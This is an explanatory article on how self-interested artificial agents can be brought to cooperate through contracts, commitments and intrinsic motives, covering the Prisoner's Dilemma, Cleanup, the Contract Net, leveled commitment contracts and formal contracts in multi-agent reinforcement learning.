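# Contracts, Intrinsic Motives and Autonomy in Cooperation among Artificial Agents

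## Why self-interested agents fail to cooperate

Cooperation among artificial agents is a topic on the border of computer science and economics. It concerns how programs with separate goals in a shared environment can reach results that are better for all of them than what each would get by looking after itself. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal or reward. The goal usually comes from a person or organisation, called the agent's principal, such as a shopper whose software haggles over a price or a firm whose software bids for computing time. A self-interested agent has an objective that counts only its own payoff, or its principal's.

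A principal can rarely see everything its agent knows or does, so the result may differ from what the principal intended. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, call this difference "agency loss", a term from economics. Even with no agency loss, two agents can leave both their principals worse off than necessary, because serving one principal well may mean taking something from the other. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, regard this second problem as the harder one.

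### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The two choices together determine each agent's payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the following payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell.

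| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the story that gives the game its name, two prisoners can each stay silent or inform on the other. The payoffs are negative because they represent years in jail.

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so agent 1 does not need to guess what agent 2 will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The game is symmetrical, so the same holds for agent 2. Both agents therefore defect and get −2, when both could have had −1 by cooperating.

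A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is one, since an agent that switched to cooperating would lower its payoff from −2 to −3. It is the only one in the table. If both agents cooperate, either can gain 1 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that agent can gain 1 by defecting. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because a promise with no consequences for breaking it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

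Welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −4 when both defect. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. Self-interested agents consider only their own payoffs, so in equilibrium both defect and welfare is at its lowest.

All this reasoning assumes that the payoffs contain everything the agent cares about. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, calls that assumption fundamental to the games being dilemmas at all. People often behave as if they care about more than the payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated about 37 per cent of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas they played only once. An equilibrium is therefore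 an outcome that is stable for players with given objectives, and it predicts behaviour only if the players have those objectives.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines social dilemmas somewhat more loosely, using four payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for a lone defector and S ("sucker") for a lone cooperator. The definition requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition excludes games in which agents would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Agents must also have at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

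In the table R is −1, P is −2, T is 0 and S is −3, so every condition holds and both motives are at work. The Stag Hunt, a related game in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, has fear without greed. An agent defects only if it doubts its partner, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Giving agents confidence in each other is therefore enough to secure cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent does better by defecting even if it is certain the other will cooperate.

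### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Few real situations consist of a single simultaneous choice. A Markov game extends the table to a world that changes as the agents act. It is written ⟨S, s₀, A, T, R, γ⟩ in the notation of Christoffersen and colleagues, where S, T and R have new meanings. S is the set of possible states, and play begins in state s₀. At each step every agent picks an action, and A is the set of all possible combinations of their actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the combination of actions. R gives each agent a reward, which also depends on the state and everyone's actions. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 today.

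An agent's policy, πᵢ, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Its payoff is the discounted total of rewards it can expect when all the agents follow their policies:

Vᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E is the expected value, sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the actions all the agents take at that step. Welfare is the sum of the Vᵢ. An equilibrium is now a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own Vᵢ by changing only its own policy. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state.

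"Cooperate" means something different in a Markov game than in the payoff table, where it is one of two moves. As Leibo and colleagues point out, no single step or turn in a Markov game is cooperative in itself. Cooperation is a property of a whole policy, often a matter of degree, and the agents have to learn how to carry out such a policy.

Much of this research uses Cleanup, a small video game that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used with five players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Apples grow in a field, and an agent receives a reward of 1 for each one it collects. The field is watered by a distant river, where waste builds up. The more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow back, and above a certain level none grow. The game starts just past that level. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for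 it and can't pick apples while they are at the river. As long as some others clean, each agent does best by staying in the field, but if they all stay there, no apples grow and no agent earns a reward.

Cleanup has too many possible policies for anyone to confirm by hand that it is a social dilemma, so Hughes and colleagues tested it by experiment. They removed some agents' ability to clean, gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning, and trained both kinds. They then plotted what one more cooperator or one more defector would earn for each number of cooperators already present. The payoffs in this plot, known as a Schelling diagram, met the many-player version of the conditions above.

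Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary learning agents that received only their own rewards, and these failed to find socially good outcomes. Besides incentives, they identify delay as an obstacle, because the benefit of cleaning the river in Cleanup arrives long after the act and a learning program has trouble connecting the two. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects because defecting earns it more reward, but an agent in Cleanup may also neglect the river because it has never discovered the benefit of a clean one. Poor results in Cleanup may therefore not be due to selfishness alone.

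### Where an agent's objective comes from

Learning agents of the kind Hughes and colleagues used are reinforcement learners: they try actions, receive rewards and shift towards whatever earned more. A designer writes the reward function, and that function is the objective. One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of how much reward agent i can expect after taking action a in state s, and after every step corrects it:

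Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the reward the agent just received, plus the best it can expect from the next state s′, minus its old estimate, and α sets the size of the correction. The only reward in the formula is the agent's own, rᵢ. Other agents' gains and losses affect the estimate only if they later change what agent i receives.

Self-interested agents can learn hostility without being programmed for it. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents in Gathering, a game in which each agent can collect apples or fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Firing earned no reward, but agents trained where apples were scarce learned to fire often, since removing a rival left more apples for them. Agents trained where apples were plentiful fired less.

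These agents are thus selfish by design, and the design is easy to reverse. In *SocialJax*, a collection of social dilemmas for learning agents, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithm with individual rewards to produce selfish behaviour and with a common reward to produce cooperation. However, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the whole team receives a single score, an agent cannot tell whether its own action or a teammate's earned it. A common reward also requires one designer to control every agent, which is seldom the case when the agents belong to different principals.

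A language-model agent gets its objective less directly. Training gives the model certain dispositions, and a prompt then describes the situation and often the goal. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the table above with 3 added to every number, which changes nothing strategically. When the models played each game once, all the recent ones almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The average score was 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

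By contrast, Affonso found that cooperation rates in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma ranged across 25 models from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The developer's identity predicted the rate better than model size or reasoning ability did. One model tested in both studies, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated in 57 per cent of Affonso's rounds but defected in Tewolde's single-round games.

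Repetition probably accounts for much of that gap, because an agent that counts only its own points has reason to cooperate while the other can still retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 models always defected in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible, as one would expect if they had been cooperating for their own benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end. The wording of the prompt may matter too. Tewolde and colleagues stated the goal explicitly, while the sample prompt Affonso prints gives the points and the history and asks for a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes from a survey of such experiments that extra information in the prompt fairly easily changes how the models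 play. One therefore cannot infer what a language model is pursuing from the payoffs alone.

Newer models still have this problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a harder version of Cleanup in which agents must also work out which tools clear which waste. Teams of five copies of one model played five trials on the same map and could not communicate. Most teams did better once they had learned the tools, but fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. When five different models played together, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing, which reduced its own return. In the companion game, where apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them unpicked, every team eventually picked them all. This happened even though the strongest model's private notes discussed the dilemma explicitly, which suggests that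 a model may describe a social dilemma correctly and still fail to resolve it. However, the study used only three random set-ups per game, and the hidden rules make it hard to distinguish confusion from free-riding.

### Two places for the reason to cooperate

If defection is the best choice for a self-interested agent, a remedy has to change either the situation or the agent. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a research agenda published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde argues for redesigning the interaction "as opposed to the agent's objectives and goals", which allows the agents to stay as selfish as they were. The simplest example is a contract that moves enough reward from defectors to cooperators to make cooperation the better choice. The agents' reason to cooperate then depends on something outside them enforcing the contract, and it disappears when enforcement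 ends.

The other remedy keeps the payoff table the same but changes how an agent ranks the outcomes in it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, add a weighted share of everyone's welfare to what each agent maximises. Because the reason to cooperate is now part of the agent's own objective, it also applies in later games, including those for which nobody has written any rules. However, it does not protect the agent, which still gets −3 if it cooperates out of concern for a partner who defects.

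Well before language models existed, Jim Doran distinguished agents that cooperate only to further their own goals from agents that cooperate at least partly for the good of a group. He did so in a panel discussion published as *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997), where Timothy Norman added that agents with no prior inclination to cooperate can still do so by negotiating a binding agreement.

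A contract and an intrinsic motive can have the same formula. Guo and colleagues include in *SocialJax* a method called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This can be described as a standing payment between selfish agents or as a set of agents that each care somewhat about the others. The practical differences are who can cancel the arrangement and whether it binds an agent that arrives from elsewhere. Tewolde argues for outside terms largely because of such newcomers, since nobody on an open platform can assume that every participant has received the same moral instruction, or that the instruction will survive pressure to earn more. Huang and colleagues answer that no contract can foresee every circumstance, so some of the loss will remain unless the agents themselves care about it.

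Whether either remedy reduces an agent's autonomy depends on which kind of autonomy is meant. It can be the freedom to choose how to pursue a given goal, to choose the goals themselves, or to refuse a request or break a rule. A heavy penalty for defecting leaves an agent's goal unchanged but leaves it fewer worthwhile ways to pursue that goal. Building concern for others into the objective forbids no action, but the designer then chooses part of the agent's goal. The agent does not choose a purely selfish objective either.

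## Contracts and commitments in early multi-agent systems

The earliest contracts between programs were meant to divide work, not to deal with selfishness. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, wanted to split one large problem among many processors, or nodes, none of which had enough information to solve it alone. No central controller handed out the tasks. A node with a task to pass on had to find a suitable idle node, while idle nodes looked for work, and Smith matched them through a form of tendering.

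### Sharing out work by tender

A node that needs a task done is the manager of that task, and the node that does it is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and nodes often hold both at once for different tasks.

Smith's main example is a network that maps vehicle traffic from sensor readings. Node 25 has plenty of processing power but no sensors, so it needs other nodes to collect signals for it. As manager, it broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, including node 25's position; the conditions a bidder must meet (having a sensor and being in area A); the information a bid must contain; and a deadline. Nodes that do not meet the conditions ignore the message. The others rank the announcements they have received by distance to the manager, because nearby managers are easier to reach, and bid to the nearest one just before its deadline. Node 42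 sends a bid that gives its position and lists three sensors. Node 25 compares the bids to find a set of contractors that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and awards node 42 a contract to supply data from two of its three sensors.

The contractor can send interim reports with partial results, and it sends a final report when it finishes. It may also split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it the manager of its own subcontractors. The original manager can end the contract at any time with a termination message. The contractor then stops work and ends any subcontracts still running.

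Both sides choose their partners, using different criteria. After bidding, though, a contractor has little choice, because bids are binding. A node that has made several bids may win several awards, which it must then work through in order. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards but decided against it, because every award would then need at least one more message. He could decide based on message traffic because the contractors had no interests of their own to protect.

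None of these messages contains a price. All the nodes work on the same overall problem, so a bid describes only what a node can do, and the manager accepts it as true. A contractor faces no penalty for poor work, and if it breaks down, the manager announces the task again.

The contractor's own wishes matter little in the later formal model of *Formalising the Contract Net as a Goal-Directed System* (d'Inverno and Luck, 1996). A contract exists only if the task is a goal of both manager and contractor. The award adds the task to the contractor's goals, and termination removes it. d'Inverno and Luck reserve the word "autonomous" for agents with motivations from which they generate their own goals, and a contractor does not need such motivations. It can decide which tasks interest it enough to bid for, but an award then gives it the manager's goal directly, with no need for persuasion.

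### Paying for effort that the manager cannot see

Agents that belong to different owners have to be persuaded to help each other. Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, notes that the Contract Net relies on idle agents readily taking on tasks and doing their best, and asks what could replace that willingness. One agent can threaten or reward another, and Kraus concentrates on rewards.

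The simplest reward is barter, in which one agent helps another now in return for help later. Barter often fails because the agent that needs help may be unable to return the favour, or the agent that could help may have no tasks it wants to hand over. Money avoids this problem because the helper does not need a favour in return. Kraus therefore proposes a payment system for artificial agents, with any profits going to their owners.

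Payment does not guarantee good work, since the contractor chooses how much effort to make and prefers to make less. A manager that can observe the effort can withhold payment unless the effort is sufficient. A manager that sees only the result can still do well if a given level of effort always produces the same result, because it can then pay only for the right result. The problem is harder when the result depends partly on luck.

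Kraus illustrates this with cleaning robots that belong to two companies in neighbouring cities. One robot has rubbish to collect far from its colleagues, so it hires a robot from the other company, and it is too busy elsewhere to watch. Low effort costs the contractor 1 and brings in rubbish worth 8 with probability 3/4 or 10 with probability 1/4. High effort costs 2, and the probabilities become 1/8 and 7/8. The contractor could earn 1 by doing something else. To get high effort, the manager looks for payments r₁ (when the result is 8) and r₂ (when it is 10) that leave it the most profit while meeting two conditions:

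(1/8)r₁ + (7/8)r₂ − 2 ≥ 1

(1/8)r₁ + (7/8)r₂ − 2 ≥ (3/4)r₁ + (1/4)r₂ − 1

The first condition, individual rationality, requires the contract to be at least as good for the contractor as its alternative. The second, incentive compatibility, requires high effort to be at least as good for the contractor as low effort. A fixed fee cannot meet the second condition. With a fee of 3, for example, the contractor would net 1 from high effort and 2 from low effort, so it would choose low effort. With a fixed fee, the manager does best to expect low effort and pay 2 for it, which leaves an average profit of 6.5.

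In Kraus's solution, the manager keeps a fixed 6.75 and the contractor gets the rest, either 1.25 or 3.25. The contractor in effect buys the job for 6.75 and bears all the risk. High effort earns it 3 on average, or 1 after costs, and low effort earns it 1.75, or 0.75 after costs. The contractor therefore chooses high effort even when nobody monitors it, and the manager makes 0.25 more than with the best fixed fee.

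This solution suits a risk-neutral contractor, which cares only about its average earnings. A risk-averse contractor prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, so it wants extra pay for uncertain earnings. The manager then has to work out the cheapest way to induce each level of effort before choosing one. A camera at the site may be worth having in this case, even if its picture is imperfect, whereas it adds nothing with a risk-neutral contractor. Kraus also considers contractors that have information the manager lacks, such as how up to date their databases are. The manager can offer them a menu of contracts designed so that a contractor's choice reveals this information, which bidders in the Contract Net volunteer truthfully.

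The contractor in the example has no reason to cheat, but the manager does, because it pays after the work is done. Kraus suggests that a manager's concern for its reputation may be enough to make it pay if the two deal with each other repeatedly. For a single job, something outside the agents may have to enforce payment, for instance by holding the manager's owner responsible.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

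Even when payment is enforceable, a contract that looked profitable can become unprofitable if a machine breaks down or a better offer arrives. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) observe in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that a manager in the Contract Net could cancel half-finished work only because the contractor was indifferent to losing its effort. Contracts among self-interested agents had usually been binding whatever happened.

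Sandholm and Lesser think contracts that list what each party must do in every circumstance are seldom practical for automated agents. The agents' owners do not know everything that might happen, the number of combinations of events grows explosively, and an agent may lie about an event that only it can observe. Their alternative, the leveled commitment contract, sets a price for the job and a penalty for each party. Either party can leave, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The size of the penalties determines how binding the contract is, from hardly at all when they are zero to almost completely when they are very high.

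They prove the value of this with an example. A customer needs a task done, and a supplier can do it. Each will later receive one outside offer for the same task. The customer's outside offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, so it expects to pay 50 elsewhere. The supplier's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55. Both know these ranges, but neither sees the other's actual offer. The two agents cannot agree on a binding contract, because the customer would refuse any price above 50 and the supplier any price below 55.

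Now suppose the contract sets a price of 52.5, a penalty of 30 for the customer and a penalty of 20 for the supplier. Once the offers are in, the supplier decides first whether to leave. If it stays, the customer will leave when its outside offer plus 30 is less than 52.5. The offer must then be below 22.5, which has a probability of 0.225. A supplier with an outside offer of b therefore does better by leaving if

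b − 20 > 0.225(b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

which means that b must be above about 87. The averages work out as follows.

| | Probability | Customer's net cost | Supplier's net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier leaves | 0.21 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 98.5 − 20 = 78.5 |
| Supplier stays, customer leaves | 0.18 | 11.25 + 30 = 41.25 | 43.5 + 30 = 73.5 |
| Both stay | 0.61 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Overall | 1 | 45.8 | 61.7 |

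The customer saves about 4 compared with having no contract, and the supplier earns almost 7 more. They gain because they deal with each other mainly when their outside offers are poor. When both stay in the contract, the customer would have paid 61 elsewhere on average, and the supplier would have earned only 43.5.

A straightforward supplier would leave whenever its offer was above 72.5, the contract price plus its penalty. This supplier waits for 87, because the customer might leave first and pay 30. With an offer of 80, it would make 60 by leaving but expects about 65 by staying. Both parties may hold out in this way, so a contract can stay in force even though each would be better off paying to end it. Sandholm and Lesser show that leveled commitment is worthwhile despite such tactics, and can even improve on a binding contract that both parties would have accepted. One sufficient condition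 is that the supplier's offers have an upper limit and the customer has some chance of an offer below the supplier's average offer.

These gains are averages, and a particular departure can do more harm than good. If the customer leaves for an offer of 20, it pays 50 including the penalty and saves 2.5. A supplier whose only other offer is 5 then ends up with 35 instead of 52.5. Still, the example suggests that agents don't have to give up freedom in order to cooperate, since here they can reach an agreement only because they are free to leave it. They do need a way to make whoever leaves pay the penalty.

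### Commitment as a state of mind

Kraus, Sandholm and Lesser treat a contract as existing once two agents have agreed to it. Other researchers asked what must be true of the agents themselves before they count as committed to each other. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following the rules of the road, with a convoy, where they act together.

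*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains the difference with a convoy of two drivers. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. A might realise that it does not know where B lives, give up the goal as impossible and speed away. Or B might pull over with engine trouble, and A might drive on, believing that B now knows the way. The possibility of such misunderstandings alone means that neither driver can rely on the other.

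Their remedy depends on mutual belief: both agents believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two agents have a joint persistent goal p if

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both want it to become true;
- they go on mutually believing that each has p as at least a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible or that the reason for it has gone.

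An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately concluded that p is achieved or impossible and is trying to make that known to both. The definition therefore obliges agents to communicate. When B recognises its street, it has to signal to A before turning off. Neither driver may give up just because it suspects that the other has.

Levesque and colleagues compare this persistence to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a team whose members quit at the first doubt would fail and leave everyone worse off. The comparison is limited because the two drivers want the same thing, while agents in a social dilemma may not. The definition also makes joint commitment hard for rivals to achieve. If one party to a treaty suspects the other's aims, no joint commitment exists, even if the other party thinks it does. Levesque and colleagues accept this and say that their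 theory provides no way to detect deception. The theory describes how committed partners behave but does not explain how agents with opposed interests could become partners.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) also defines collaboration by what the participants believe and intend. In its example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. She makes the appetiser, he makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They need a mutual belief about how to make the dinner, though the plan may be incomplete at first, and each must intend that the whole dinner gets made. Each must also intend that the other succeeds, so Kate will avoid using a pan when Dan needs it. This intention is an intrinsic motive, but it is limited to the dinner. Kate and Dan may also contract out the dessert. The model is for agents that share a goal, and it complements Kraus's work on incentive contracts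 from the same year, which is for agents that have to pay for help.

### Commitment as a public fact

Munindar Singh (1999) rejected defining commitments by what agents think, arguing that most applications involve autonomous agents of different designs, whose beliefs and intentions nobody can reliably determine. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh instead defines a commitment as a public relation between a debtor, which owes something, and a creditor, to which it is owed. The commitment arises within an organisation, such as an online marketplace, that can penalise a debtor for failing to deliver.

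Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. On Singh's view, Bianca has made a commitment even if she does not intend to keep it and Alessia doubts her, and Alessia can complain if the camera never comes. If the commitment consisted of mutual belief, Alessia's doubts would mean there was no commitment, and she would have no grounds for complaint. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats likewise has a commitment to every ticket holder, although it cannot have the goal of boarding them all.

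Singh also argues that agents cannot in general create mutual belief by exchanging messages that may take any length of time to arrive, because the sender never knows for certain what the receiver knows. He says researchers avoided this problem by tacitly assuming that one message was enough. This is not entirely fair to Levesque and colleagues, who openly state their assumption that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. Still, this is a strong assumption for agents that communicate over a network and come from different designers.

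Cristiano Castelfranchi, a theorist of autonomy and social action, was an early supporter of this view and also holds that social relations do not reduce to states of mind. According to Singh, however, Castelfranchi gives the parties' beliefs, goals and intentions a much larger role in defining commitment. Singh prefers to leave them out of the definition so that an observer can judge from events alone whether a debtor has met its commitment. As a result, his definition states what an agent owes without explaining why the agent would deliver it.

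### The life of one purchase

A commitment has four parts, written C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent): the debtor owes the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. If Bianca asks 200 euros for her camera, her offer creates

C(Bianca, Alessia, Alessia pays 200 euros, Bianca delivers the camera)

The table traces this commitment through the operations Singh describes. The state names come from *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019).

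| Operation | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Bianca makes the offer | The commitment is conditional |
| Detach | Alessia pays | The commitment is detached: Bianca owes the camera outright |
| Discharge | Bianca delivers | The commitment is satisfied |
| Cancel | Bianca withdraws | The commitment is terminated if Alessia has not paid, violated if she has |
| Release | Alessia tells Bianca not to bother | The commitment is terminated |
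| Delegate | Bianca passes the duty to a dealer | The dealer becomes the debtor |
| Assign | Alessia passes her claim to her brother | The brother becomes the creditor |

If the offer has a deadline and Alessia misses it, the commitment expires. If she pays but Bianca can no longer deliver in time, Bianca has violated the commitment. Bianca can also satisfy the commitment by delivering before Alessia pays. Alessia would then have a camera and no duty to pay for it, because Bianca's offer commits only Bianca. A cautious seller can instead make the buyer's promise the antecedent, by offering to send the camera if the buyer commits to paying on receipt.

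### Autonomy and interdependence

Singh argues that commitments reconcile agents' autonomy with their dependence on each other. Completely autonomous agents would coexist but could not rely on one another. A commitment lets others rely on the agent that makes it, the debtor. It takes effect only through the debtor's own communications, whereas a designer can impose an obligation on an agent without asking it. The debtor can also choose how to deliver. For example, a shop that owes a customer a cello string can take it from any shelf.

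The debtor can even cancel without the creditor's consent. Singh opposes regimentation, which means building a system so that agents cannot break its rules. He prefers to let agents break commitments and face the consequences. A marketplace might excuse a seller who refunds the buyer after a tsunami destroys its factory, but expel one who cancels because the price has gone up. Under a leveled commitment contract, both sellers could cancel by paying the same penalty, without giving a reason. Singh's marketplace treats them more fairly, but it has to find out why each of them cancelled. Sandholm and Lesser designed their contracts to make such inquiries unnecessary.

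Castelfranchi would limit the debtor's freedom more by requiring the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists. Otherwise, he argues, an agent could "commit" itself to harming another, which is a threat. Singh replies that the creditor can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it, and that a malicious agent could do harm without one. He adds that a shop's offer is valid while the customer is still silently considering it. Singh's reply works better for offers than for threats, because releasing an agent from a commitment to do harm does not stop it from doing harm.

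How far the reconciliation holds depends on whether agents use their freedom to back out. Telang and colleagues combine public commitments with private goals and give agents rules for keeping the two consistent. For example, an agent that needs another's help to reach a goal might make a new offer when its old one expires. They prove that cooperating agents that follow suitable rules end up with matching goals and commitments, but the proof assumes limits on the agents' autonomy. Without these limits, an agent may drop a goal or cancel a commitment at any time, and the guarantee no longer holds. Singh relies on the marketplace and its penalties to handle the remaining risk, and says that a customer they fail to protect may have been wrong to join the marketplace.

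## The case for binding contracts among learning agents

Singh's debtors can break a commitment, and a marketplace then has to deal with the consequences. Christoffersen and colleagues proposed a stricter design in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the first version of *Get It in Writing*. Their design makes the consequences automatic by building them into the environment in which the agents learn. Before play starts, self-interested reinforcement learners can sign a contract that moves reward between them according to what they do. Each agent then pursues its own reward, including the transfers.

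Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, selfish agents with access to such contracts reach the highest welfare the game allows, rather than merely improving on mutual defection.

### A fine for defecting

Suppose the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
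|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

A lone defector's payoff falls from 0 to −1.5, while its victim's rises from −3 to −1.5. If both defect, the two fines cancel out. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so it strictly dominates defecting.

The same holds for any fine f greater than 1. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and −f by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −3 + f by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating gives the higher payoff in both cases exactly when f > 1, because defecting gained an agent 1 in the original game.

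The contract leaves total welfare in each cell unchanged, because whatever one agent pays, the other receives. It raises welfare only by changing which cell the agents choose. When both cooperate, neither pays anything, so raising the fine from 1.5 to 15 would cost them nothing.

### From a fine to a general contract

In a Markov game, a contract has to cover many states and actions. Christoffersen and colleagues define it as a function θ that assigns a transfer θᵢ(s, a) to each agent i for every state s and every combination of actions a. The transfers are zero-sum:

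Σᵢ θᵢ(s, a) = 0

Agent i receives reward when θᵢ is positive and loses reward when it is negative. In Cleanup, for example, a contract could transfer a little reward from the agents in the apple field to another agent whenever it clears waste.

Christoffersen and colleagues then add a negotiation to the start of the game. The result is the augmented game, which has three stages:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a set of permitted contracts.
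2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects it.
3. If all accept, they play the original game with rewards Rᵢ + θᵢ. If any agent rejects, they play it with the original rewards Rᵢ.

A Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for predicting the outcome of this game, because it allows empty threats. For instance, agent 2 might threaten to reject every contract that leaves it with less than −0.5. If the proposer believed this, it would give way, and agent 2 would never have to carry out the threat. But rejection would leave agent 2 with −2, so it would do better to accept an offer of −1. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring every agent to do what is best for it from each point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

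### Why selfish agents choose the best outcome

The central theorem states that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game maximises welfare. It requires that agents fully observe the state and each other's actions, that the set of permitted contracts is rich enough, and that there is a single proposer.

Suppose first that a single controller runs all the agents, sees everything and wants to maximise their total reward. Its best plan assigns each agent an action in each state. Let W* be the welfare this plan produces.

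A contract can enforce the plan by fining any agent that departs from it. The fine must exceed whatever the agent could gain by departing. In a game where an agent can earn at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future rewards total at most 100, so a fine above 100 outweighs any gain in ordinary reward. Enforcement requires full observation, because the fines depend on the state and on everyone's actions, and the agents must know the state to follow the plan. The permitted contracts must also include one with these fines.

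The contract must also be acceptable to everyone. Let vᵢ be what agent i expects to get if there is no contract. The proposer can add fixed payments that leave each of the other agents with slightly more than its vᵢ. A fixed payment of c can be spread over the game as c(1 − γ) per step, which adds up to c after discounting. The other agents then gain by accepting, and the proposer, as agent 1, keeps almost

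W* − (v₂ + … + vₙ)

Now suppose an equilibrium had welfare W lower than W*. Each of the other agents would still get at least its vᵢ, because it could reject any contract that gave it less. The proposer would therefore get at most W − (v₂ + … + vₙ) and could do better by switching to the contract just described, so the outcome could not be an equilibrium.

The proposer keeps whatever is left of the total after the others have received their vᵢ. It therefore gains from every increase in the total, and reaches the best collective outcome by pursuing only its own reward.

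The argument assumes that an agent accepts a contract whenever accepting is better for it. This is straightforward with two agents. If several agents vote simultaneously, one that expects another to reject loses nothing by rejecting too, so the result also depends on each agent voting as if its vote were decisive.

The theorem by Christoffersen and colleagues is stronger than most results about cooperation because it rules out bad equilibria as well as showing that better outcomes are possible. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts each make it possible for rational agents to reach an outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, but bad equilibria can remain. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, constant defection is still an equilibrium alongside cooperation.

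### Who gets the gain

Maximum welfare does not mean that everyone benefits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W* is −2, and agent 2 expects −2 without a contract. A proposer can therefore keep −2 − (−2) = 0 for itself. It does this by adding a fee to the fine, so that agent 2 pays it 1 whatever happens:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
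| **Agent 1 defects** | −0.5, −2.5 | −1, −3 |

Both agents still do best by cooperating. Agent 1 now gets 0 and agent 2 gets −2, which is what agent 2 would have got if both had defected. With a fee of 0.99 instead of 1, agent 2 would gain from signing, but only by 0.01. With the plain fine of 1.5, each agent would have got −1. The two contracts produce the same total welfare, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

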